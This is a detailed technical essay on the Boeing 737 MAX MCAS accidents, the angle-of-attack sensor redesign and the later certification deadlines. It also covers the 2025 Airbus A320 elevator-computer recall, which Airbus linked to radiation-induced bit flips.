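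This crew did what Boeing had assumed pilots would do, but took longer than the four seconds Boeing had assumed. The captain cut the power more than two minutes after declaring an urgent problem to air traffic control, and he had help from a third pilot.

None of the three checklists the captain used included an instruction to land at the nearest suitable airport, so he continued to Jakarta. In the maintenance log, he reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the control column feels. He did not mention the stick shaker, which he thought was a result of the other problems, or that the power to the trim motor had been cut. But his separate safety report to the airline said that the speed trim system had run "to the wrong direction".

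Working from the log, the engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the left air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and ran the prescribed tests, which the aircraft passed. The log did not record what had worked the night before, so the next crew did not know this when they took over the aircraft. Information had also been lost on Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, when the 777's ADIRU restarted and no longer had a record of a failed accelerometer.

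MCAS used the left vane on both flights. The two flight-control computers normally alternated in running MCAS, but the left one always ran it first after power-up. A fault in the left vane was therefore more likely to reach MCAS than one in the right.

### Flight 610

Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 06:20 local time on 29 October, and the stick shaker activated as the nose lifted. The first officer noticed that the airspeed readings disagreed, and then that the altitude readings did too. He asked the controller what altitude the radar showed. The radar almost certainly displayed the altitude that the aircraft was transmitting, which would not have been an independent check.

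When the flaps retracted, automatic trim moved the stabiliser nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. One unit is one degree, and zero is the nose-down limit. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them prevented MCAS from acting, although nothing suggests he knew this. Almost three minutes later the flaps retracted again and MCAS resumed. The cockpit recording contains no discussion of the retraction.

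In the remaining six and a half minutes, the recorder captured at least 26 automatic nose-down commands, about one every 15 seconds, and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. In one typical cycle, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.2 to 4.7 units in six seconds, and the captain took eight seconds to trim it back to 6.3. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots' switches could with the flaps up, so the pilots had to trim for longer than MCAS did to reverse each command.

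The captain did this successfully for more than five minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer spent about a minute finding the checklist for unreliable airspeed and then read it aloud between calls from air traffic control. Neither pilot cut the power to the trim motor.

Just before 06:31, the captain asked the first officer to take control. The published excerpts from the cockpit recording contain no mention by the captain of how much he had been trimming. The first officer used much shorter inputs:

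| Local time | Trim input | Stabiliser afterwards (units) | Pull on first officer's column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:08 | First officer, 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 06:31:15 | MCAS, 3 seconds, then first officer, 1 second | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:19 | First officer, 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 06:31:27 | MCAS, 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:36 | First officer, 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
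| 06:31:43 | MCAS, 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb |

In these roughly 45 seconds, MCAS trimmed nose-down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for eight. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, answered that it was OK. At 06:31:46, eight seconds before the recording ended, the first officer trimmed for two more seconds. The aircraft was already descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

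### Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive warning that a false reading from one angle of attack sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim, and instructing crews to respond with the runaway stabiliser procedure. Ethiopian Airlines had recorded its compliance with the directive before Flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board.

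According to the final report by Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), both vanes read normally during the takeoff roll. Shortly after liftoff, the left reading fell to 11.1° and rose to 35.7°. It then reached 74.5° within three quarters of a second, while the right vane read about 15°.

That last jump works out to about 50° per second, so a rate limit on this one sensor could have caught it. The monitor would also have had to keep the sensor flagged after the jump, because the reading then stayed high. Comparing the two vanes would have exposed both this fault and the Lion Air bias, which a rate limit would have missed.

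Several of the aircraft's other systems reacted to the mismatch, but this did little to help the crew. The flight director, which shows pilots what pitch to fly, removed its pitch guidance from both displays when the left and right commands disagreed. It compared the commands only below 400 feet above the ground, so the guidance came back when the aircraft climbed through that height eight seconds later, although the left side was still using the false angle.

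The flight management computer detected a large difference between the left and right airspeeds and stopped sending valid commands to the autothrottle. The only sign of this was a mode display that kept reading "ARM" when it should have changed to "N1". The engines stayed near takeoff power. Later in the flight, the left stall-warning computer calculated a minimum speed above 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed. By that calculation, the aircraft could not fly safely at any speed, but the computer did not flag the result as invalid.

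The captain engaged the autopilot on the third attempt. It stayed on for 32 seconds and lowered the nose to reach the false minimum speed. The crew began retracting the flaps while the autopilot was on, and the flaps were fully up about four seconds after it disconnected. This met the last condition for MCAS to activate.

MCAS first activated at 05:40:00 UTC and moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain was pulling with about 90 pounds (41 kg) of force but trimmed for only two seconds. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS activated again. He interrupted it and trimmed for nine seconds, which brought the stabiliser back to 2.3 units. The first officer twice suggested cutting power to the trim motor, the captain agreed, and they did so 38 seconds after the first activation. MCAS issued a third command, but the stabiliser did not move.

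### Why the cut-out was not enough

The cut-out stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser at 2.3 units, half its setting before the first activation. It also disabled the pilots' electric trim switches, leaving only the manual wheel. The first officer tried the wheel and said it was not working. Both pilots had to keep pulling with an average force of 94 pounds to hold the nose up.

Speed made this much harder. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew cut power to the trim motor, and it later reached between 360 and 375 knots. Aerodynamic forces increase with the square of the speed, so at 250 knots they would have been less than half as large as at 365. According to FlightGlobal, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the crew's failure to reduce thrust had made manual control extremely difficult.

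After about two and a half minutes, the crew restored power to the trim motor. They made two short nose-up inputs and tried to engage the autopilot again. About five seconds after the last trim input, MCAS activated for the fourth time and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0 units. In 3.5 seconds, the nose went from 0.5° above the horizon to 7.8° below it. The recorders stopped 23 seconds after the activation began, with the aircraft more than 40° nose-down at about 500 knots.

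When the Flight 610 captain trimmed, the stabiliser moved at about 0.2 units per second. At that rate, Flight 302's crew would have needed more than ten seconds of continuous trimming to return their stabiliser to 4.6 units, and would then have had five seconds to cut the power again. The cut-out could therefore save the aircraft only if the crew first reversed the trim MCAS had applied.

### The dispute over the left vane

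Ethiopian investigators (the EAIB) blamed electrical faults that had existed since the aircraft's production. AIN (2023) reports that, in their view, these faults made the sensor's heater fail, which caused the false readings. The flight recorder showed that the heater lost power when the readings went wrong. The aircraft also had earlier faults. In December 2018, pilots reported erratic altitude readings and rolling under autopilot. Shortly before the accident, the auxiliary power unit failed and a cockpit power outlet stopped working. The EAIB pointed out that a bird strike could not explain any of these problems.

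The NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. It said it had given the Ethiopian investigators evidence for this, which they left out of their report. The BEA also considered a bird strike the most likely cause. Its comments, reproduced in a pilots' forum thread called *Official Report*, describe wind-tunnel tests and a failure analysis by the manufacturer that ruled out every scenario except an impact.

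The Ethiopian side searched the airport for traces of a bird strike. According to Fear of Landing's *The faulty AOA sensor on Ethiopian flight 302*, the NTSB objected that this search took place eight days after the crash and did not cover taxiway D, which the aircraft was flying over when the vane failed.

The bird strike explains the recorded data better than an electrical fault does. The heater warms the vane, so losing the vane would also break the heater's circuit. A heater failure alone might let a vane freeze, but a frozen vane holds its reading, as happened on the two Airbus flights. This vane's reading jumped by almost 40° in under a second. The false angle also reached the ADIRU and the stall-warning computer together, although each had its own resolver. An electrical fault would have had to corrupt both signals at once, while anything that turned the shaft would have changed both.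 Nothing in the evidence connects the earlier electrical problems to the sensor.

MCAS was designed so that one failed sensor could activate it, whatever caused the failure. A bird striking a vane on an airliner's nose is foreseeable.

### Design, maintenance and crews

The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they concluded that Boeing set the events in motion, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors. Euronews' *Report into Indonesia jet crash that killed 189 points to Boeing, pilots* (2019) lists maintenance problems and inadequate training among these.

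The Ethiopian report placed the probable cause almost entirely with the aircraft, in which MCAS repeatedly commanded the nose down because of false angle-of-attack data. The BEA wanted the report to add five factors concerning the crew. According to AIN's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023), these included not following the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable airspeed before MCAS first activated, and the captain's insistence on engaging the autopilot. The NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments because the Ethiopian bureau had not included them in its report.

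The investigators also disagreed about documentation. Before the Lion Air crash, pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The Ethiopian report made a similar criticism, which the NTSB called misleading because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before Flight 302. The correction is fair, but the information did not make the task easy, as Flight 302's crew recognised the need for the cut-out within 38 seconds and still lost control.

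The criticisms of the crews seem justified, since reducing thrust would have helped Flight 302 and a proper handover might have saved Flight 610. But they are a weak defence of the design, which depended on crews mishandling no more than about one false activation in 10,000 if such activations occurred at the maximum permitted rate. Three crews faced the fault, and two lost their aircraft. If the failure rate had been one in 10,000, the chance of two or more losses in three attempts would have been about three in 100 million. Three flights are a small sample, and two of them involved the same aircraft, but no plausible allowance for this makes a rate of one in 10,000 credible.

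Boeing's assumption about the pilots was wrong, but the sensors did not fail unusually often by the standard it had used. The "major" class allowed the MAX fleet seven or eight false activations a year, and two bad vanes in less than five months is within that rate.

The second crash killed all 157 people on Flight 302. According to Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments*, regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months while they and Boeing changed the aircraft.

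## 2019–2026: comparing the sensors and adding a third source on the 737 MAX

The FAA cleared the 737 MAX to fly again on 18 November 2020, after Boeing rewrote the flight-control software so that one bad vane could no longer trigger MCAS. In its account of the changes, the FAA (2020) used the term "valid erroneous" for data that the ADIRU flags as valid even though the vane is bent or the sensor is misaligned. Most of the redesign deals with such data.

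### Comparing the two vanes

Each flight-control computer now receives the readings from both vanes and compares them once the flaps are up. If the readings differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, the software switches off MCAS for the rest of the flight. It also switches off the speed trim function, which moves the stabiliser when the aircraft departs from its trimmed speed. A caution light comes on, but the pilots do not have to respond. Boeing based the threshold on the sensors' tolerances and the differences that normal airflow causes between the two sides of the nose.

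If the readings agree to within 5.5°, the computer takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the previous result was 3°, the left vane reads a steady 3° and the right vane swings between 0° and 6°. The middle value stays at 3°, whereas an average would swing between 1.5° and 4.5°. Boeing added this step to handle oscillations too small for the comparison to catch.

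The FAA does not mention that the middle value can rise only when both readings are above the previous result. A single vane that reads a few degrees too high therefore cannot push the value over the MCAS threshold and can only limit its fall. If the true angle drops from 10° to 2° while the left vane reads 5° too high, the result stops at 7°.

### Limiting the damage

Other changes limit what MCAS can do if a false reading still gets through. MCAS now activates only if the angle of attack rises past the threshold while the flaps are up and the pilots are flying manually. Each such rise allows one activation, which can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5° in total. The pilots can still interrupt MCAS by trimming, but this no longer triggers a new full command five seconds later. MCAS resets only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold.

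The software also compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and speed trim shut off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the limit so that the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone.

These limits matter most when the comparison fails to catch bad data. If a flock of birds damaged both vanes during a climb and both readings jumped to 74°, the readings would match and MCAS would activate. But it would move the stabiliser only once, and the pilots could trim it back, as the captain of Flight 610 repeatedly did.

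MCAS also continues to work with a single vane if the ADIRU has flagged the other as failed. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because such a failure could cause only one MCAS command. The second reason is stronger because it holds even if the failures are not independent.

### Comparing the two computers

While reviewing MCAS, Boeing and the FAA found that a very unlikely fault inside one flight-control computer could also move the stabiliser, and that the pilots would have had to respond in time. Each computer now calculates the trim commands itself and compares them with the commands that both computers send. If one computer's commands are wrong for a total of one second, the other takes over and blocks them.

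This count goes up during a disagreement and down during agreement, whereas the A330's one-second count returns to zero as soon as a disagreement ends. If this count rises and falls at the same rate, a fault that is present more than half the time will eventually trip it, even if no single burst lasts a second. Spikes of 0.4 seconds every 1.2 seconds, like those in the A330 example, still would not trip it.

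Both computers use the same sensor data for this comparison, because ordinary differences between the left and right sensors could otherwise make two working computers disagree. A warning light came on for this reason during Boeing's test flights, and Boeing had to revise the software. But two computers with the same false angle of attack will calculate the same wrong command, so this check cannot detect a bad vane.

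### The Lion Air fault with the new software

Suppose the true angle of attack is 4° when the flaps retract. With the 21° bias on Lion Air's aircraft, the left vane reads 25° and the right vane 4°. The difference is almost four times the threshold, so the software switches off MCAS.

The requirement for a rise in angle of attack would probably have been enough on its own. The left reading was already high before the flaps retracted, so it would not have risen past the threshold afterward. The same is true of Flight 302, where the vane failed shortly after liftoff, while the flaps were still out.

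The "AOA disagree" alert, which Boeing has now enabled on every MAX, would also have appeared. Collins's repair instructions now require a final independent check for bias, which might have kept the sensor off the aircraft. The FAA also required airlines to test both sensors on every MAX before it returned to service.

However, the comparison protects only MCAS and speed trim. With the same fault, the captain's stick shaker would still activate at takeoff, and the captain's airspeed and altitude readings would still be too low. The pilots would have to work out which side was wrong.

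### Why two sensors are not enough

Readings of 25° from the left vane and 4° from the right fit two explanations equally well: the left vane reads 21° too high, or the right vane reads 21° too low. A more sensitive comparison would detect smaller disagreements but could not identify the faulty vane. If a third sensor reads 5°, the left vane is probably faulty.

MCAS does not need this information, because the aircraft can do without MCAS. EASA wrote in *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that its flight tests had shown that the MAX remains stable and can land safely without the system.

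A stall warning is harder to give up. If the software silences it whenever the vanes disagree, the pilots may get no warning of a real stall, but leaving it on may force them to fly with a false warning, as the crew of Lion Air Flight 43 did for 96 minutes. The same problem affects airspeed and altitude, because the pilots need at least one reading they can trust.

EASA's broader concern was that, over successive generations of the 737, Boeing had made more and more systems depend on angle of attack while relying heavily on pilots to cope if one vane failed. In simulator tests, EASA confirmed that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews an excessive workload. Boeing revised the procedure before the MAX returned to service, and pilots could now stop a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. EASA also banned the MAX from certain approaches that require very precise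 navigation. Boeing had not adequately tested how a failed vane would affect them, and EASA's own simulator tests did not fully show they were safe.

EASA asked Boeing to consider a third physical sensor. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing studied the idea and decided against it. EASA accepted that adding one would be a major engineering task because of the 737's old architecture, in which separate computers process the sensor signals, and that no rule required it. Boeing instead proposed better monitoring of the existing vanes and a switch that lets pilots choose the source of their air data.

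A third vane would have made it possible to identify a single faulty vane, but two faulty vanes could still have outvoted a good one, as happened on the Airbus flights with frozen vanes. A third source that does not use a vane avoids much of this problem.

### Calculating angle of attack without a vane

Such a source is often called a synthetic sensor. AviationPros' *Foreign Regulators Demand Substantial New Changes to Boeing 737 Max Flight Controls* describes it as an indirect calculation of angle of attack from other sensors. A related system on Boeing's 787, Synthetic Airspeed, helps the flight-control computer identify false data. Boeing rejected that system during the MAX's original development, according to an internal ethics complaint by the engineer Curtis Ewbank.

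The simplest calculation is pitch minus the angle of climb, or flight-path angle, which holds in steady flight with the wings level and no wind. The sine of the flight-path angle is the vertical speed divided by the airspeed. These are plausible figures for an airliner:

| | Cruise | Just after takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| True airspeed | 230 m/s (447 knots) | 80 m/s (156 knots) |
| Pitch | 2.5° | 16° |
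| Vertical speed | 0 | 12 m/s (2,360 feet per minute) |
| Flight-path angle | 0° | 8.6° |
| Estimated angle of attack | 2.5° | 7.4° |
| Error from a 10 m/s vertical gust | 2.5° | About 7° |

The gust causes an error because the estimate uses the aircraft's motion relative to the ground, while the true angle of attack depends on its motion relative to the air. An upward gust raises the true angle at once, before the pitch and vertical speed have changed much. The error in radians is roughly the gust's speed divided by the airspeed, so the same gust causes about three times as large an error just after takeoff as in cruise.

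A confirmation time helps with short gusts but not with a lasting updraft, such as the air rising over a mountain range. In a lasting updraft the aircraft rises with the air, so its true angle of attack returns to normal while the estimate stays too low.

Turns cause another error. In a level turn at 60° of bank, an angle of attack of 10° produces a pitch of only about 5°, so the simple formula gives half the true value. A practical system has to correct for bank or stop making the comparison in steep turns.

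At an airspeed of 230 m/s, a vertical wind of just 2.4 m/s would be enough to exceed the 0.6° limit that the A330's ADIRU used when it compared angle of attack with pitch. A check that strict is suitable for maintenance messages, but it would be unsafe to use it to reject a sensor.

### How accurate a tiebreaker has to be

An estimate with an error of 7° would be a poor replacement for a vane, but it can still show which of two disagreeing vanes is wrong. Suppose the Lion Air aircraft is climbing as in the table, and the left and right vanes read 28.4° and 7.4°. The estimate is 7.4°, which matches the right vane. If a 10 m/s downward gust then reduces the true angle to about 0°, the vanes read 21° and 0° while the estimate is still 7.4°, which is 7.4° from the right vane's reading and 13.6° from the left's.

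The estimate identifies the correct vane as long as its error is less than half the difference between the vanes. A 21° bias allows an error of up to 10.5°, but a 5.5° difference allows only 2.75°. A 10 m/s gust in cruise would cause an error just within that smaller limit, but the same gust after takeoff could make the estimate point to the wrong vane. A designer could therefore use the estimate to settle large disagreements quickly, and wait longer or make no decision when the disagreement is small.

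### What the estimate shares with the vanes

The estimate is most useful when its inputs cannot fail together with the vane. Pitch comes from gyroscopes and accelerometers, which a bird strike or a misaligned vane does not affect, but the same ADIRU that processes the vane's signal also calculates pitch. A unit that mislabels its data, like the one on Flight 72, could corrupt both, so it would be safer to check each vane against pitch from the other side's ADIRU.

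Airspeed is less independent, because the MAX corrects it for angle of attack. If a false reading makes the airspeed 15 knots too low in the takeoff example, the calculated flight-path angle rises from 8.6° to about 9.6°, which makes the estimate 1° too low. That hardly matters when the vane is wrong by 21°.

Altitude can cause a larger error. A constant altitude error of 300 feet does not affect vertical speed, but if the error grows to 300 feet over ten seconds, a vertical speed calculated from altitude alone is wrong by 9 m/s, almost as bad as the gust in the table. Accelerometers can smooth out such a change, but using them means relying more on the ADIRU's inertial part.

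Ice remains a common cause of failure because it can freeze the vanes and also block the probes that measure air pressure, which would affect the airspeed and altitude used in the estimate.

### Boeing's enhanced system

Boeing's solution, which it calls enhanced angle of attack, consists of five software monitors that check whether each of the two existing vanes behaves as expected. The US law that requires the system uses the word "synthetic", and *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* (Broderick, 2023) describes it as a third source of data. However, the system has no third vane, and Boeing's public descriptions do not mention a continuous estimate like the one above.

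Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three situations that the monitors cover:

- **At takeoff**, the vane should briefly turn to a high angle as the nose lifts.
- **After takeoff**, once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the reading should fall to near zero.
- **After a bird strike**, the vane may turn to a very high angle and its heater may stop drawing current.

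If a vane fails one of these checks, the software flags its data as faulty and keeps it from other systems, or replaces it with a default value. The pilots' displays show "AOA FAIL" and identify whether the left or right vane failed, so the crew no longer needs a long checklist to find the bad side. The pilots also get a switch that turns off a false stick shaker. Canada's regulator had demanded this switch, which serves as a backup in case a fault gets past the monitors.

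The Lion Air sensor would probably have passed the takeoff check, because its vane moved normally. It should have failed the next check, because a reading 21° too high cannot fall to near zero in normal flight. On Flight 302, the reading jumped to 74.5° and the heater lost power, which is the pattern Boeing describes for a bird strike. The monitor tests only for this pattern, so its result would not depend on the cause, which investigators dispute.

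A vane that freezes before takeoff should fail the first check. But none of the three checks clearly covers a vane that freezes at a normal angle later in the climb, as two did on Lufthansa Flight 1829. If only one vane freezes, the comparison between the vanes should eventually reveal it. If two freeze at similar angles, detection depends on the two monitors that Boeing does not describe.

The default value can prevent a 21° error from corrupting the airspeed, but unlike a real estimate, it does not follow the true angle of attack, so it cannot be used to warn of a stall.

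### Testing the monitors

Boeing inserted simulated failures during test flights, and its test pilot reported that the monitors caught each one. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation for angle-of-attack sensor failures. They concluded that one of the new monitors would have caught every failure they found.

This is better evidence than Boeing had for its original assumptions about pilots, because it comes from real failures in service. But it is weak evidence about faults that have not happened yet. Its strength also depends on how many failures the engineers found, a number that Boeing's article does not include. If they found 100 and the monitors missed none, the true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. It could be higher if Boeing designed the monitors with the same failures in mind.

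The flight records could give stronger evidence about false alarms, because almost all the vanes in them worked. If the monitors raised no false alarms in three million flights, the rate would very probably be below one in a million flights. Boeing's article reports only the failures the monitors caught, but false alarms matter too, because each one takes a good vane out of use on an aircraft that has only two.

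### The 2022 law and the certification of the 737-10

Boeing and EASA agreed to introduce the enhanced system on the 737-10, the largest MAX, and then retrofit it to the rest of the fleet. In December 2022, the US Congress required this as part of a compromise over cockpit warnings.

An earlier law required new aircraft types certified after a set deadline to have a modern crew-alerting system. The 737 still used the older separate lights and messages, and Boeing had not yet obtained certification for the 737-7 and 737-10. Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10* reports that Congress waived the deadline for both models and in return required safety improvements to the whole MAX fleet.

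The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) lists these improvements as a synthetic enhanced angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalents of both. Under the law, starting one year after the 737-10 is certified, the FAA may no longer issue an airworthiness certificate to a newly built MAX without the improvements. Starting three years after that certification, nobody may operate a MAX that lacks them. Boeing, as holder of the type certificate, must pay for the improvements.

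Boeing flew the last planned certification test of the 737-10 in July 2026, after 976 flights and more than 2,060 flight hours, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October 2026. EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026) gives the resulting upgrade deadlines as 20 October 2027 for new aircraft and 20 October 2029 for existing aircraft registered in the US.

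### Too slow?

The final deadline falls almost nine years after the FAA let the MAX fly again and nearly eleven years after the Lion Air crash. In October 2020, EASA's executive director, Patrick Ky, expected development to take 20 to 24 months (Fortune, 2020). In January 2021, Boeing promised the changes within two years. By June 2023, Broderick reported, Boeing was planning for FAA approval in 2024. Because the legal deadline is measured from the certification of the 737-10, each delay in that certification also postponed the retrofit of aircraft already in service.

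Some critics had wanted a third sensor before the MAX returned to service. The British Airline Pilots Association proposed one in its 2020 comments to the FAA, according to AirInsight. Virginie Fricaudet, who lost her sister on Flight 302 and leads an association of victims' relatives, demanded the same of EASA, as AviationNews.eu's *Europe lifts flight safety ban on Boeing 737 MAX jet* reports.

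EASA replied that the MAX was already safe with the changes made for its return. It classed the enhanced system as an improvement for problems that did not make the aircraft unsafe. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX* also notes that the regulator that requested the system did not make it a condition for the return to service. Ky also told the European Parliament that the 737's crew-alerting system needed improvement but that regulators should proceed step by step, because changes could bring new risks. The history of the A330's memorisation period supports that caution.

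The retrofit also requires new wiring in the cockpit and the electronics bay, which airlines would ideally install during scheduled heavy maintenance. Boeing began fitting this wiring to new aircraft in the summer of 2022, so those aircraft should need less work.

EASA's reply is convincing for MCAS, since the 2020 software would have stopped the repeated commands on both accident flights. It is less convincing for the false stall warnings and unreliable airspeed, because the crew must still work out which side's data is wrong. EASA wanted to reduce these effects, and they can still occur on aircraft without the retrofit.

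The argument about new risks justifies careful testing, but not tying the retrofit deadline to the 737-10. Congress could have set a separate deadline for certifying the enhanced system on the models already in service. A fixed retrofit date three years after the law would have fallen in December 2025, ten months before the FAA certified the system, so Congress might have had to extend it. But a fixed date would have given Boeing a reason to finish the safety system first, even if the 737-10 was late.

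## 2025–2026: corrupted data in the A320's elevator computer

In the earlier incidents, the false data came from a sensor or from the unit that processed its signal. On 30 October 2025, an A320 pitched down in cruise, and Airbus's analysis pointed to data corrupted inside a flight-control computer, a fault that comparing sensors cannot detect.

JetBlue Flight 1230 was flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board. It was at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather, according to the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026, which the independent site NTSB Reports reproduces. The aircraft pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

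Even a short drop can injure people on an aircraft. Anyone not strapped in leaves the floor once the aircraft accelerates downward at more than 1 g, and at 1.2 g it loses only about 20 feet in the first second. The NTSB's preliminary report does not include the accelerations on Flight 1230.

The affected computer was an elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which moves the control surfaces in response to commands from the sidestick or the autopilot. The A320 has two ELACs, and three other computers can also move the elevators or the spoilers on the wings. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if ELAC 2 fails.

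JetBlue told the FAA that ELAC 2 had a pitch fault and that flight-recorder data showed this computer was the cause, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. The autopilot stayed on throughout. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably happened while control was passing from one ELAC to the other.

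The fault message and the switchover suggest that the aircraft's monitoring did detect a problem. Investigators have not said whether ELAC 2 moved the elevators wrongly until ELAC 1 took over, or whether the switchover disturbed them.

### The recall

On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". According to its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the problem affected only the ELAC B computer running software version L104. Earlier software on the same hardware was not affected, and neither was any software on the other model, the ELAC E. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

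EASA made the alert mandatory the same day. Its *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) required airlines to return affected aircraft to the previous software version, L103+, before any flight after 29 November, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. The work took about three hours of labour. Technicians could load the old software into some computers but had to replace others.

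About 6,000 of the roughly 11,300 A320-family aircraft in operation were potentially affected, according to The National (2025). By 1 December, fewer than 100 still had to be modified, according to Airbus (2025). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need the change. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that the recall barely disrupted some airlines, but JetBlue still had 50 of its 150 affected aircraft on the ground on the Sunday afternoon.

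FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes L104's purpose as protecting against loss of control in flight, so going back to L103+ meant giving up some protection. That was probably still the right choice, because airlines already had experience with L103+ and nobody could say how often L104 would cause another pitch-down.

EASA acted after a single event and before anyone had established the cause. Its position had changed little by July 2026, when its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. EASA now accepted other unaffected ELACs besides those with L103+, but still called the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". The radiation explanation comes from Airbus. EASA did not mention radiation in either directive, and neither did the NTSB in its preliminary report, which referred instead to a concern with the design of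 the ELAC's software.

### How a particle changes a number

High-energy particles from space strike atoms in the upper atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, including neutrons. Science in School's *What does particle physics have to do with aviation safety?* reports about 300 times as many neutrons at 12 km, slightly above a typical cruising altitude, as at sea level. When a neutron hits an atom in a microchip, the fragments can release enough electric charge to change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Engineers call this a single-event upset. It usually does no lasting damage, and the error disappears when the computer next writes to that location.

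The effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose a computer stores the elevator angle in hundredths of a degree, so that 1° is stored as 100. Flipping the bit worth 1 changes the angle to 1.01°, which nobody would notice, but flipping the bit worth 1,024 changes it to 11.24°. A flip can also turn a function on or off if the computer stores that setting as a single bit.

Such upsets are probably common. *Single Event Upset*, an analysis by Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), quotes an estimate of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory at the peak of a solar storm on 11 November 2025. Radiation at cruising altitude was nearly ten times normal at the time, so the ordinary rate would be about six.

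If each ELAC had one megabyte of equally sensitive memory, it would have a flipped bit about once every 170 hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each carrying two ELACs and flying ten hours a day, would then have about 700 flips a day. These figures are rough because the sensitivity of memory chips varies widely, but they show that almost all flips must be harmless or corrected.

### Catching a flipped bit

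A single parity bit cannot show which bit flipped. Error-correcting memory uses several, each covering a different group of bits, so that it can locate the error. The simplest version, a Hamming code, protects four bits of data with three check bits. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 in a seven-bit word, and the computer sets them so that each of these groups contains an even number of ones:

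- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If bit 6 flips, the groups for check bits 2 and 4 become odd. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, so the computer flips bit 6 back.

If bits 5 and 6 both flip, the groups for check bits 1 and 2 become odd, while the third group stays even because it contains both errors. Adding 1 and 2 gives 3, so the computer flips bit 3 to correct the word. Bit 3 was right, so the computer passes on a word with three wrong bits as good data. Practical systems usually add another check bit to detect double errors.

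Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, points out that error-correcting memory also does not protect data once it has moved to the processor's own registers and cache, which hold the numbers the processor is working on. Daniels, a software engineer, worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear system, whose developers kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software restored it from the other two.

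Redundant hardware provides the main protection. Each ELAC has two channels that check each other, like the A330's computers, and a single particle should corrupt only one of them. If the channels disagree, the computer can shut down and let the other ELAC control the elevators. As with sensors, the comparison has to tolerate small or brief differences, so a wrong command may move the elevators slightly before the computer shuts down.

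### Why these defences may have failed

Software doesn't affect how often particles hit a chip, so the space physicist Matthew Owens presumed, in Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), that the older software, L103+, keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious. If so, the newer L104 must have lacked some protection that L103+ had, or used data in a way that made an existing protection ineffective.

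In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025), a specialist in system safety, considered another possibility, that computers with L104 also had more sensitive hardware. Airbus's instructions are evidence against this, because they allowed technicians to repair some of the computers just by loading L103+. Ladkin also suggested that L104 might contain a new action that depends on a stored condition, and that corrupted data could make this condition appear true.

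Daniels offers a guess that L104 added a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software did not keep enough copies of critical data. For example, one channel might work out whether the aircraft needs a nose-down correction and store the answer as a single bit. If the other channel reads this bit instead of working out its own answer, one bit flip makes both channels command the same nose-down movement, and the comparison passes because their results agree. The two flight-control computers on the 737 MAX have a similar weakness when they share a false angle of attack.

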